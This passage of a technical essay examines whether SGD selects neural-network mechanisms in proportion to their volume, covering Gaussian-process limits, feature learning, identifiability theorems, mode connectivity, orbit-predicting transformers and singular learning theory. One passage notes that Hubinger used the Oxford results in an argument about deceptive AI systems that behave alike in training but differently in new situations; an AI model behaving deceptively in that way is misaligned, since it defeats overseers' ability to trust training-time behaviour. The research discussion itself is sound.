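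The counterexample does not show that training and random sampling favour different mechanisms, because infinitely wide random networks that fit the data have no task-specific features either. But it is directly relevant to the MNIST experiment, in which Mingard and colleagues trained every layer of a finite network and compared the results with a Gaussian process that has no features. The trained networks may have learned features and still produced nearly the same functions, or they may have learned hardly any. Mingard's condition for the match, that the weights outside the last layer stay close to their starting values, does not follow from the theorem, which covers only hidden weights that do not move at all. When gradient descent trains every layer of a very wide network, the hidden weights move very little, but the match is generally no longer exact.

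### Training every layer

If gradient descent trains all the layers of an infinitely wide network, the trained outputs still follow a Gaussian distribution, but a different one. Its mean is Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y, where Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Lee and colleagues showed that this distribution is generally not the Bayesian posterior of any model. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) likewise states that gradient descent samples from the posterior when it trains only the last layer, but not when it trains the whole network.

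The network learns no hidden features here either, even though all its weights are trained. Its output is a sum of n terms, one per hidden unit, each divided by √n. If every hidden activation moves by about 1/√n in the direction that helps fit a label, the output changes by about n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1, which is enough to fit it. The change in each activation therefore vanishes as the width n grows. Lee and colleagues checked this on 128 MNIST images with networks of three hidden layers. As they widened the networks, the relative change in the weights shrank as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n between hidden layers. They also found that the approximation gets worse as the training set grows, unless the network grows too.

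In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed that the absence of features results from how the weights and learning rates scale with width, not from width itself. If the output weights of a network of width n are about 1/n in size instead of 1/√n, tiny changes in the activations no longer change the output enough. With suitable learning rates, each hidden unit then changes by an amount that does not vanish, even at infinite width. Yang and Hu's limiting networks learned meaningful features and outperformed both kinds of kernel. However, they could compute this limit only for networks with very few layers or with linear units, and engineers did not normally use their scaling.

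Their result also shows that the scale of the output weights can determine whether SGD learns features at all. P_B(f|S) doesn't reflect this because, as in Peleg and Hein's experiments, rescaling the output weights can affect SGD but leaves P_B(f|S) unchanged.

### Whether fitting the data changes the hidden layers

In an online discussion of the Oxford results, a commenter called interstice argued that randomly sampled wide networks can't learn features, and doubted that their match with SGD would extend to complex tasks. Mingard replied that the NNGP is a collapsed version of a wide network and contains no information about the weights in each layer, so its lack of features doesn't prove that the networks lack them. He expected that if very wide networks were sampled at random until one fitted the data, all of that network's layers would differ, on average, from purely random ones.

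interstice pointed out what this would imply. Freezing the hidden layers does not change the distribution of functions at infinite width. If the hidden layers of sampled networks nevertheless changed, feature learning and inductive bias would be "uncoupled". Mingard answered that this was exactly his claim. interstice thought it was false, and later found a paper showing that the weights keep their prior distribution in every layer but the last.

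A short argument shows that interstice was right for infinite width. Let δ be the probability that a random network's kernel, on some fixed set of inputs, differs noticeably from K, and let P(S) be the probability that a random network fits the training set S. The probability that a network's kernel differs and it also fits S is at most δ, so among the networks that fit S, the share whose kernel differs is at most δ/P(S). As the width grows, δ goes to zero and P(S) approaches a fixed positive number, so this share goes to zero.

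This argument can fail at finite width. P(S) falls roughly exponentially with the number of training examples. With 10,000 images and 1,024 hidden units, δ/P(S) could easily exceed 1, so the bound would rule out nothing.

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the posterior over functions of finite networks converges to that of the NNGP as width grows. They tested this on a tiny dataset by drawing two million random networks at each of four widths and randomly choosing which to keep, with a higher chance for those that fitted the data better. This left 3,187 networks at a width of one unit per layer and 8,596 at a width of 1,000. The widest networks' predictions were indistinguishable from the NNGP's but clearly different from those of the neural tangent kernel.

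Mingard also argued that features matter because they let a small network represent the target function, not because they improve its inductive bias. Suppose a network is only just wide enough to represent the function. If its early layers are random, no choice of output weights will make it fit, so any network that does fit must have special early layers, whether SGD or random sampling found it. Very wide layers don't need to be special, because they already contain enough random functions to combine.

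The XOR network with two threshold units supports the first part of this argument. With weights and biases drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, only one random hidden layer in 48 contains a pair of gates from which the output unit can compute XOR. Every random network that computes XOR has such a pair, so requiring the right outputs greatly changes the distribution of hidden layers. With 100 hidden units, all but about three random hidden layers in a million contain a suitable pair, so a network can fit XOR with an ordinary random hidden layer.

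The second part is more doubtful. interstice compared widening a narrow network until training the last layer is enough to fit the data, resampling all its weights until it fits, and training it with SGD. interstice saw no reason for the three methods to generalise in the same way, and noted that the widened network cannot reuse features on new tasks. Mingard agreed that width affects inductive bias. He called his own view a conjecture that needed a rigorous comparison of finite networks trained by SGD with those found by random sampling.

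### Features spread over many neurons

John Wentworth accepted the proof that individual neurons barely change in fully trained wide networks, but questioned whether this means the networks can't learn features. Interpretability researchers often find features in combinations of many neurons, and tiny changes could add up along the right combination. He suspected that people were misinterpreting the theorem and wanted someone to apply ordinary interpretability methods to such networks.

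interstice replied that adding up many neurons also adds up their original random activity, which would usually swamp the change. There are exceptions. If one weights each neuron by its influence on the output, the combination changes as much as the output does. But interstice expected almost all other combinations to stay the same.

Wentworth's point does apply to theorems about individual weights. Hron and colleagues proved that each weight's posterior converges to its prior, except for the final bias. This includes the output weights, which together must still fit the data. So such a theorem can hold even when the weights change in a coordinated way. Hron and colleagues also warn that we can infer little from it about finite networks.

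The kernel gives a better answer because it adds up the contributions of all the neurons. Wentworth had suggested principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most across a set of inputs. The positions of the inputs along these components depend only on the kernel, so if the kernel on a fixed set of inputs does not change, neither do the positions, however many neurons each component involves. *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024) reports a stronger result for randomly sampled networks, which is that the joint posterior over all the weights converges to a standard Gaussian in KL divergence after a change of coordinates for the output weights. A feature spread over a thousand hidden units is then no more probable in networks that fit the data than in untrained ones.

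These answers apply to infinite width and a fixed dataset. interstice described an experiment that compared SGD on finite networks with the solution given by each network's own tangent kernel. The kernel solution was less accurate by 0.5 percentage points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on part of ImageNet. After hearing this, Wentworth was moderately more inclined to believe that infinitely wide networks don't learn features. Wentworth asked whether ordinary networks should then stop learning features as they get bigger. interstice thought not, because engineers usually make networks deeper as well as wider, and the kernel becomes fixed only when depth is small relative to width.

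### How much the features change and how useful they are

*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025), which Mingard later co-wrote, bears on his claim about uncoupling. It distinguishes the strength of feature learning (how much the hidden representations change) from the quality of the features (how much they help). It measures quality as the test error of the network's neural tangent kernel minus the test error of the trained network.

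By this measure, features can help a great deal. One task uses staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term builds on the one before. Beyond about 1,000 training examples, ordinary networks had errors orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. On CIFAR10, by contrast, a wide residual network performed about as well as its kernel until the training set reached roughly 10,000 examples.

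Göring and colleagues then trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones to test whether measures of strength could distinguish useful learning from memorisation. The change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish them for a convolutional network on CIFAR10. It did on staircase functions, where it rose for the true labels at around 3,000 examples. But this difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's outputs by 100, which had little effect on test error.

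Another measure is whether a layer devotes its dimensions to a few features, which people often take as a sign of feature learning. With 20,000 staircase examples, the last hidden layer showed this pattern in the network trained on shuffled labels, which had a test loss of 6.4. The same layer showed a diffuse pattern in the network trained on true labels, which had a test loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Using this measure on that layer to choose between the networks would therefore have favoured the one that generalised worse.

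The experiments show only that the amount by which features change does not predict how much they help generalisation. The paper's other title, *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, could suggest the stronger claim that features don't matter for generalisation. The experimental finding fits Mingard's view that a network's hidden layers can change without affecting how it generalises, but the staircase results count against his view that features do not improve inductive bias. Those results do not show that SGD is responsible for the improvement, because the study did not include randomly sampled finite networks, which might also beat the kernel.

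### Random sampling at finite width

Recent theory gives a reason to expect that such networks would learn features. Once its hidden layers are fixed, a finite random network has exactly Gaussian outputs, with its own kernel K. If the likelihood penalises squared errors, the training data multiply the probability of that kernel by a factor proportional to

exp(−Yᵀ(I + 2K)⁻¹Y) / √det(I + 2K),

where K is the table of similarities among the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) derives this factor for infinitely wide networks whose weights depend on one another in such a way that the kernel stays random. If the kernel is not random, its posterior equals its prior, as in the ordinary NNGP. So even infinitely wide Bayesian networks can adapt their representations to the data under a different prior.

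Suppose two training examples have opposite labels, +1 and −1. The data favour a kernel that gives them a similarity of 0 over one that gives them a similarity of 0.9 by a factor of about 2.2, and so favour hidden layers that keep the two examples apart. With 5,000 independent pairs like this, the factor would grow to about 10^1,700. But unusual kernels are rare in wide random networks, and they become rarer as the layers get wider. Whether random sampling produces task-specific features therefore depends on how much data there is relative to the width.

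Pleiss and Cunningham found that this adaptability can improve predictions. In Bayesian networks and networks trained with a penalty on large weights, accuracy rose with width and then fell. On low-dimensional datasets of up to 1,000 examples, the best networks had at most 16 hidden units per layer, while on CIFAR10 the best width was about 500 for networks that were deep enough. The decline did not always occur in networks trained without the penalty, so it may not apply to ordinary SGD.

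These results weaken interstice's argument that SGD and random sampling must learn in different ways. In the usual infinite limit neither learns features, and at realistic widths both probably do. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the two might acquire features in the same way, since engineers were not using Yang and Hu's scaling. But the formula for the kernel describes only the posterior, and an NNGP has no hidden layers, so testing the suggestion would require comparing the hidden layers of finite networks found by each procedure.

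## Agreement on tested inputs, on all inputs and after further training

If people have tested a network on every possible input and will never change its weights, its mechanism is irrelevant to someone who cares only about what the network does. For example, a network that computes XOR on two binary inputs can receive only four inputs. Once somebody has checked all four, and as long as the weights stay the same, no output depends on whether the network uses mechanism A ("at least one input is on, but not both") or mechanism B ("a without b, or b without a").

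Few networks meet these conditions. Suppose a and b can take any value between 0 and 1. One version of mechanism A outputs 1 when a + b is between 0.5 and 1.5, and one version of B outputs 1 when a and b differ by more than 0.5. Both compute XOR at the four corners of the unit square, but they disagree on half of its area. At the centre, for example, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

Modifying the networks can also reveal the difference. For example, a new output unit could compute AND from A's hidden layer but not from B's.

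The example also suggests the objection that perhaps only one mechanism can produce a given set of outputs on all inputs, since testing more inputs can distinguish mechanisms. Any result about full functions would then also be a result about mechanisms.

### What a hundred labels say about the full function

Mingard and colleagues describe their test-set functions as a "coarse-graining" of the functions on the full input space. It is very coarse, since the experiment used 10,100 of the about 10^1,888 possible MNIST images (784 pixels with 256 shades each). Each test-set function represents a large group of full functions, and its probability is the sum of theirs. SGD and random sampling could therefore agree on the probability of every group but distribute it differently among the functions within each group.

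If two networks agree on 100 randomly chosen digits, they probably disagree on less than 3% of similar ones, because a pair that disagreed on 3% would agree on all 100 only about 5% of the time. Since errors on different images were nearly independent, the match between SGD and the Gaussian process should also hold for other digits from the same source. It may not hold for unfamiliar images, where even networks that differ only in their random seed can disagree.

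A much larger test set would not solve the problem, because functions would recur too rarely to count. If we record a network's exact numerical outputs instead of labels, the probability of any one function falls to zero, because the slightest change to the output unit's bias changes every output. The Oxford explanation that some functions have far more volume than others therefore makes sense only for coarse-grained functions.

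Hubinger, who used the Oxford result in his argument about deceptive AI systems, said that by functions he means functions over all inputs, not just the training data. The experiment with seven binary inputs comes closest to this, since it recorded the outputs on all 128 possible patterns. The MNIST results are evidence about how networks generalise to ordinary digits, but Hubinger was asking how systems that behave alike in training will behave in new situations.

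In an online discussion of the Oxford papers, one commenter objected to the focus on functions between finite sets. The researchers had argued that any continuous input space can be divided into finitely many pieces. The commenter replied that this discards the distances between inputs, which most learning methods rely on. For example, suppose we cut a bell curve into narrow strips and move some of them 100 million units away. The curve's differential entropy, a measure of complexity that ignores distance, stays the same. But if we want to transmit a number drawn from the distribution and can accept small errors, the scattered version is much harder to encode.

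Joar Skalse, a co-author of the papers, replied that discrete complexity measures don't capture everything but are still informative, since most measures give similar results for most objects. He added that estimating probabilities by sampling requires a discrete set of functions anyway, and asked for alternatives. The commenter responded that measures may give similar results for the same object but not for an object and its discretised version.

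Skalse is right that counting requires some grouping. But the choice of groups determines which differences between networks affect the count, and adding more inputs of the same kind may not reveal the others. In the XOR example, a single test at the centre would distinguish two networks that no number of tests at the corners could tell apart.

### Whether the full function fixes the weights

A network is called identifiable if its outputs on all inputs determine its weights. In 1992 Sussmann proved an identifiability theorem for networks with one hidden layer. Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* extended the result to tanh networks with any number of layers. Under conditions that look mild, the exact outputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight and bias, apart from two kinds of change that leave the function the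 same. One can relabel the hidden units or, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reverse the sign of a hidden unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights. Fefferman published the full proof in 1994 as *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*.

The proof allows the inputs to be complex numbers. In a network with a single input t, a first-layer unit computes tanh((wt + θ)/2), which becomes infinite wherever wt + θ is an odd multiple of πi. These points are called poles, and they are evenly spaced along a vertical line in the complex plane. If w = 2 and θ = 1, they lie at −0.5 ± 1.57i, −0.5 ± 4.71i and so on. Neighbouring poles are 2π/|w| apart, which gives the size of w, and the line crosses the real axis at −θ/w, which then gives the size of θ. Infinitely many poles from the second layer cluster around each pole from the first, those from the third layer cluster around those from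 the second, and so on. The number of levels of clustering gives the number of layers, and the pattern at each level gives that layer's weights.

A ReLU network has no such poles, but it divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function within each. A unit switches on or off at each boundary between regions. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used these boundaries to study architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to relabelling and rescaling of the hidden units. Their result does not cover the network in the Oxford MNIST experiment, which widens from 784 inputs to 1,024 hidden units. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) deals with architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the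 input.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) covers nearly all remaining cases. It proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights. An open set has positive volume, but it may be only a tiny part of weight space, and the theorem does not imply that training ends inside this set.

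Grillo and Montúfar also constructed open sets of weights that are not identifiable even though the network has no units to spare. A small example with one input shows how this can happen. For any number c,

ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x) + c = x.

The left side is a network with two hidden units and an output bias of c. The network needs both units to compute x for every input. But the point c at which the units switch on or off can be anywhere, and the outputs do not reveal it.

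### Why the theorems do not rescue the inference

Where the theorems apply, they partly support the objection that the full function determines the mechanism. Two networks with the same function have the same weights up to relabelling and a change of sign or scale, so they have the same mechanism. But this doesn't help us infer mechanisms from the sampling experiments.

The theorems require equal outputs throughout a continuous region of inputs, but the experiments recorded only whether each output was positive on 100 images. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) also requires the two networks to have the same number of units in every layer and their weights to meet further conditions. Even if experimenters could measure full functions exactly, two independently trained networks would almost never compute the same function. The functions that recur often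 enough for experimenters to count them are too coarse to determine the weights.

Approximate equality is not enough either, as an example from Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, shows. Let ρ be a clipped ReLU, which works like ReLU but never exceeds 1. For every x,

ρ(x) − ½ρ(2x) − ½ρ(2x − 1) = 0.

Attaching units that compute this expression to the end of any network with one output makes the result zero everywhere, so networks with completely different depths and weights can have the same full function. Vlačić and Bölcskei then proved that nearly every network becomes identifiable if ρ is replaced with a suitable function, which can be as close to ρ as one likes. The networks that all output zero with ρ would then have different functions. But for any two of them, one could choose a replacement so close to ρ that the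 difference between their outputs would be too small to measure.

The exception to their theorem is a network with clones, which are hidden units in the same layer with identical biases and incoming weights. The next layer depends only on the sum of the clones' outgoing weights, so dividing that sum between them differently doesn't change the network's function. Fefferman and Markel exclude clones by requiring all weights and biases to be nonzero, biases in the same layer to differ in size, and certain ratios of weights not to be simple fractions. Weights drawn from a bell curve meet these conditions with probability 1. But Vlačić and Bölcskei object that practitioners would hardly call the conditions generic, since one missing connection or zero bias violates them. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020) later settled the question for tanh networks in full generality.

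Even if we knew a network's exact weights, we would still have to describe the algorithm they implement. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for their small XOR networks, so identifiability alone does not give a value for P(m|f,S).

The full function also doesn't determine how a network will respond to further training. Consider a network with one ReLU unit that computes v × ReLU(wx). The weights w = 1 and v = 1 give the same outputs on every input as w = 10 and v = 0.1. Suppose we now want a different output at x = 1 and take one small step of gradient descent on half the squared error. If the current error is e and the step size is η, the output changes by approximately

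−ηe(w² + v²),

which is −2ηe for the first network and −100.01ηe for the second. The second network therefore adapts about 50 times as fast. The two differ only in scale, which the identifiability theorems for ReLU networks ignore, and most people would say they use the same mechanism. So if two networks respond differently to further training, they don't necessarily have different mechanisms.

### Networks that rely on different cues

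In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers using CIFAR10 images with an added box, three pixels by three. The box's position depended on the correct label, so a network could get the right answer by recognising either the object or the position of the box. By changing one and keeping the other, the researchers could find out which the network relied on.

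They trained networks on data in which some of the images had such boxes, and then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network on new data, and one might expect these clean images to remove its reliance on the box. The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method of their own, which pushes the weights away from the original solution and makes the network represent images with and without boxes similarly. When 60% of the original images had boxes, the results were as follows:

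| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (small steps) | Accuracy after the new method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the object | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box in the matching position, but a random object | 90.1% | 8.75% |

On images without boxes, the two methods look about equally good. But when the box is in a random position, the first network is right only 17.5% of the time, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, and that row shows that the first network still follows the box in most cases, even though nothing in the clean images favored this.

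The table compares accuracies, so the two networks may label many clean images differently. Even so, it shows that a test can miss a large difference between networks if it lacks the relevant inputs. Someone who thinks only outputs matter could reply that this calls for better tests, not for looking inside the networks. Better tests are possible here because the researchers put the boxes in the images and knew what to vary. With an ordinary dataset, someone would first have to find out what the network might be relying on.

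Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same set of changes to the input leaves their performance unaffected. This definition uses outputs on altered inputs and is coarser than a comparison of algorithms. On binary inputs, the two XOR mechanisms respond identically to every change, so they would count as similar.

The experiments also provide evidence on whether different mechanisms lie in separate basins of the loss landscape or in one connected valley. The researchers looked for paths between the weights of a network that relied on the box and one that ignored it, along which performance stayed good. They found simple curved paths but no straight one, even after relabelling hidden units to make the networks as similar as possible. They also argue that a sufficiently large network always has some such path. This favours a connected valley. If the mechanisms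 do share one valley, we could not infer how often SGD finds each of them from how volume affects the choice between basins. But SGD would not necessarily follow a path that researchers can construct.

### Predicting orbits and computing forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planet positions. It predicted the next position in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average).

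According to Newton, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that computes this force to predict orbits should need few examples to learn to output it. After the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces for the planets in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

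They then fine-tuned it on a larger set of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its force predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of test data, and none was close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. To check that the task was feasible, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions for all five samples.

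Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. Their method tests how a network generalises from a small amount of new data, without looking inside the network. This generalisation can depend on more than the mechanism, as the example with one ReLU unit shows. The result is therefore good evidence that the transformer had no readily usable representation of force, but it is not good evidence about how the transformer computed positions.

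Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such a network might learn instead. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move from the moves so far, and about 90% or more of the networks' top predictions were legal. They then gave each board position a random label, fine-tuned the networks on 100 examples, and checked whether different move sequences leading to the same board got the same label. On this test, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained transformer was worse at giving different boards different labels (0.624, against 0.843 for the untrained one).

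The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one kind of network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require distinguishing such boards, so good performance on that task is no evidence that a network represents the whole board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more specific reason for the failure on orbits: the transformer had not learned accurate coordinates, which a network needs to calculate distances and forces. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting representation, so the transformer had to learn from the data which bins are next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and the best linear readout of its representations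 recovered the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to make their predictions more stable. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could see. For short time steps Δt, two positions are enough for Newton's method, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration,

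and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is relative to the sun. With many positions, a network can instead do what Kepler did, which is to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it. The researchers checked how well a linear readout of the hidden layers could recover the quantities that each method needs:

| Positions visible to the network | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
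|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This is more direct evidence about mechanism than the fine-tuning results because it comes from the hidden layers. But it shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it, and an R² of 0.9 means that each network also carries much of the information the other method needs. The two networks receive different inputs, so they are not an example of one function computed by two mechanisms.

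Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data. On orbits similar to the training data, however, the networks that were given more positions made more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by their accuracy on those orbits would therefore have favored the one that fits ellipses.

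## Evidence on whether training selects mechanisms by volume

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, makes it possible to estimate the volumes of some mechanisms. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many weight settings give the same outputs. It compares regions of weight space rather than functions, so it can assign different probabilities to two mechanisms with identical outputs.

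### Posterior odds from the local learning coefficient

With n training examples, the Bayesian posterior gives each setting of the network's weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL), where L is the average loss. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the lowest loss in their region get almost no probability. A region's total probability therefore depends on the volume of settings within about 1/n of its lowest loss.

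Near a solution, the volume of settings within ε of the lowest loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Substituting 1/n for ε gives n^−λ, so the region's posterior weight is about exp(−nL) × n^−λ. The free energy is the negative logarithm of this weight,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

and the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

Daniel Murfet gives a simple example in the podcast *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near a solution is a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten weights, λ is 10/2 = 5. If only eight of the weights appear in the sum, the other two can change without affecting the loss, and λ is 4.

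When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior odds in favour of the first are about n^(λ₂ − λ₁). With n = 10,000, a difference in λ of 0.5 gives odds of 100 to 1, and a difference of 2 gives 10^8 to 1. In Murfet's example, a difference of 2 corresponds to four extra free weights, so random sampling could favour one mechanism over another by that much even though both compute the same function.

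These odds are very sensitive to the loss. With 10,000 examples, an average loss 0.00046 higher cancels an advantage of 100 to 1, because 10,000 × 0.00046 = 4.6, which is approximately the natural logarithm of 100. Two networks can give every example the same label and still differ in average loss by more than 0.00046.

### What the approximation drops

The full formula also has a term that depends on a whole number called the multiplicity. Each extra unit of multiplicity multiplies a region's posterior weight by log n, or about 9 when n is 10,000. The other terms include the region's prior volume and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Researchers often treat these as one constant per region. If the constants of two regions differ by 5, the odds change by a factor of e^5, or about 148, enough to reverse odds of 100 to 1. More data makes the constants less important, but slowly. With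 a difference of 0.5 in λ, the odds from that difference alone are 100 to 1 at 10,000 examples and reach 10,000 to 1 only at 100 million.

For the XOR network built from threshold units, the two-to-one odds in favour of mechanism B come entirely from the dropped constants. A small change to the weights usually leaves all four labels correct, so each mechanism fills a solid region of weight space. With the all-or-nothing likelihood that defines P_B(f|S), the volume of good settings doesn't shrink near a solution, so λ is 0 for both mechanisms. Differences in λ affect the odds only with a graded loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy.

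Measurements by Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the constants matter in larger networks too. They limited how far a network's outputs could move from those of the trained network, and estimated the volume within each limit. For a language model and an image classifier, the volume grew roughly as the limit raised to the power N/2, where N is the number of weights, as expected if every weight mattered. If two networks have the same exponent, any difference in their volumes must come from the constants. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that λ behaves differently in other studies because those studies measure changes in loss rather than outputs, or because the Gaussian prior in their own measurements limits how much volume a flat direction can add.

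They also compared two image classifiers, each with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. The volumes differed even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. So volume can carry information about a network that its behaviour on the tested inputs does not reveal.

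The volume estimates are uncertain. Randomly chosen directions usually miss the few along which a region extends furthest, so an estimate based on them is typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close they came to the true volumes. They also did not count how often SGD reaches each kind of network, so their results do not test whether those frequencies match the posterior odds.

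### Why simple mechanisms might have more volume

The blog post *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) gives a reason to expect volume to favour some mechanisms over others. Furman argues that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data, where a program is a solution built from small parts that each use only a few inputs. His main evidence comes from looking inside networks. In one image classifier, for example, a unit that responds to dog heads takes its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

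Furman treats the program a network runs as a level between its weights and the function it computes. Networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights, but some may do nothing. If a hidden unit never switches on, its outgoing weights can take any value, and the network works like a smaller one. A simpler program would leave more weights free in this way, so it would have a lower λ and more volume. This connects simplicity to the mechanism, which complexity measures based on outputs cannot do.

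The argument is plausible, but Furman presents it as a hypothesis and says nobody has yet defined a space of programs precisely enough to make it rigorous. One of his main examples, grokking on modular addition, is also ambiguous. He says weight decay causes the network to switch from memorising to a trigonometric algorithm, so weight decay could explain which circuit training selects without any appeal to volume.

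He thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account is about 80% of the explanation. One thing it leaves out is that SGD can only find parameter settings it can reach in a reasonable time. Some settings of a large network compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random but follow a short rule. The posterior gives these settings some weight, so a Bayesian learner would find them with enough data. If SGD could find them quickly, it could break widely used cryptography. Like Hebbar and Hubinger, he expects early learning to shape later learning, an effect that has no counterpart in the posterior.

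Furman also notes that SGD has difficulty leaving solutions where the weights can change in many directions without affecting the loss, because the gradient is zero along those directions. This would favour a low λ even if SGD did not select by volume. A tendency to find low-λ solutions is therefore weak evidence that SGD selects mechanisms in proportion to their volume.

### Comparing SGD with the posterior

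Under some conditions, theory predicts that SGD will follow something close to the posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that with small steps and small batches, SGD behaves like gradient descent with added noise. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights eventually follow a tempered posterior, which is the posterior with its likelihood raised to some power. Scherlis and Belrose point out, though, that in practice the noise is stronger in directions where the loss is steeper.

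The theory describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples grows. Murfet told Filan that expecting similar changes during SGD training "is not a theoretically justified step". Experiments can still test that prediction. He also said it was unclear whether the sudden shifts the theory predicts are relevant to very large models.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) makes such a check. Its network compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and tries to reconstruct the inputs from them. Only one input is nonzero in each example. The weights assign each input an arrow in the plane, and good solutions arrange the arrows as regular polygons. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In the 6-gon, the network represents all six.

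The 5-gon has a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.069, and the 6-gon has a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The 6-gon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more numbers, two for the extra arrow and one for its bias. If the losses were equal, the posterior with 1,000 examples would favour the 5-gon by about 1,000^1.5, or 32,000 to 1. But the 5-gon's higher loss matters more as the number of examples, n, grows, and the formula predicts that the 6-gon will overtake it at about 600. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at various values of n and saw the change between 600 and 700. So for this network, the theory accurately predicts internal arrangements even with a modest amount of data.

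Chen and colleagues then trained networks with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a 4-gon, and 400 others started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss tended to stay level at values that matched the known polygons and then drop suddenly, usually as the estimated λ rose. Some runs moved from a 4-gon to a 5-gon, but none was observed to move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the 6-gon has the higher posterior probability at 1,000 examples. They suggest that such a move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. They see no necessary relation between transitions during training and Bayesian transitions, but propose that a training transition usually has a Bayesian counterpart. They do not propose that every Bayesian transition occurs in training.

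This experiment compares SGD with the posterior at the level of internal arrangements and shows that SGD can fail to make a change that the posterior favours. It doesn't measure P(m|f,S), because the 5-gon and the 6-gon compute different functions. The researchers also chose starting points that would make transitions easy to see, so the number of runs that ended in each arrangement can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training would end there.

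Hennick and De Baerdemacker predicted that SGD's weights within a region eventually follow a tempered posterior, corrected for which weights SGD can reach, and they tested this by comparing the two distributions directly. In their 2026 ICLR abstract, they limit the prediction to plain SGD and to cases where a steady state exists.

Tempering would not remove the preference for low λ. SGD's predicted density is proportional to exp(−L/D_ξ), so 1/D_ξ plays the role that n plays in the posterior. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples but 1/D_ξ is 1,000. If two mechanisms have equal loss and their λ differs by 2, the odds in favor of the one with lower λ would be 10^6 to 1, compared with 10^8 to 1 under the posterior. This calculation assumes that D_ξ is the same for both mechanisms, but in the theory D_ξ depends on λ.

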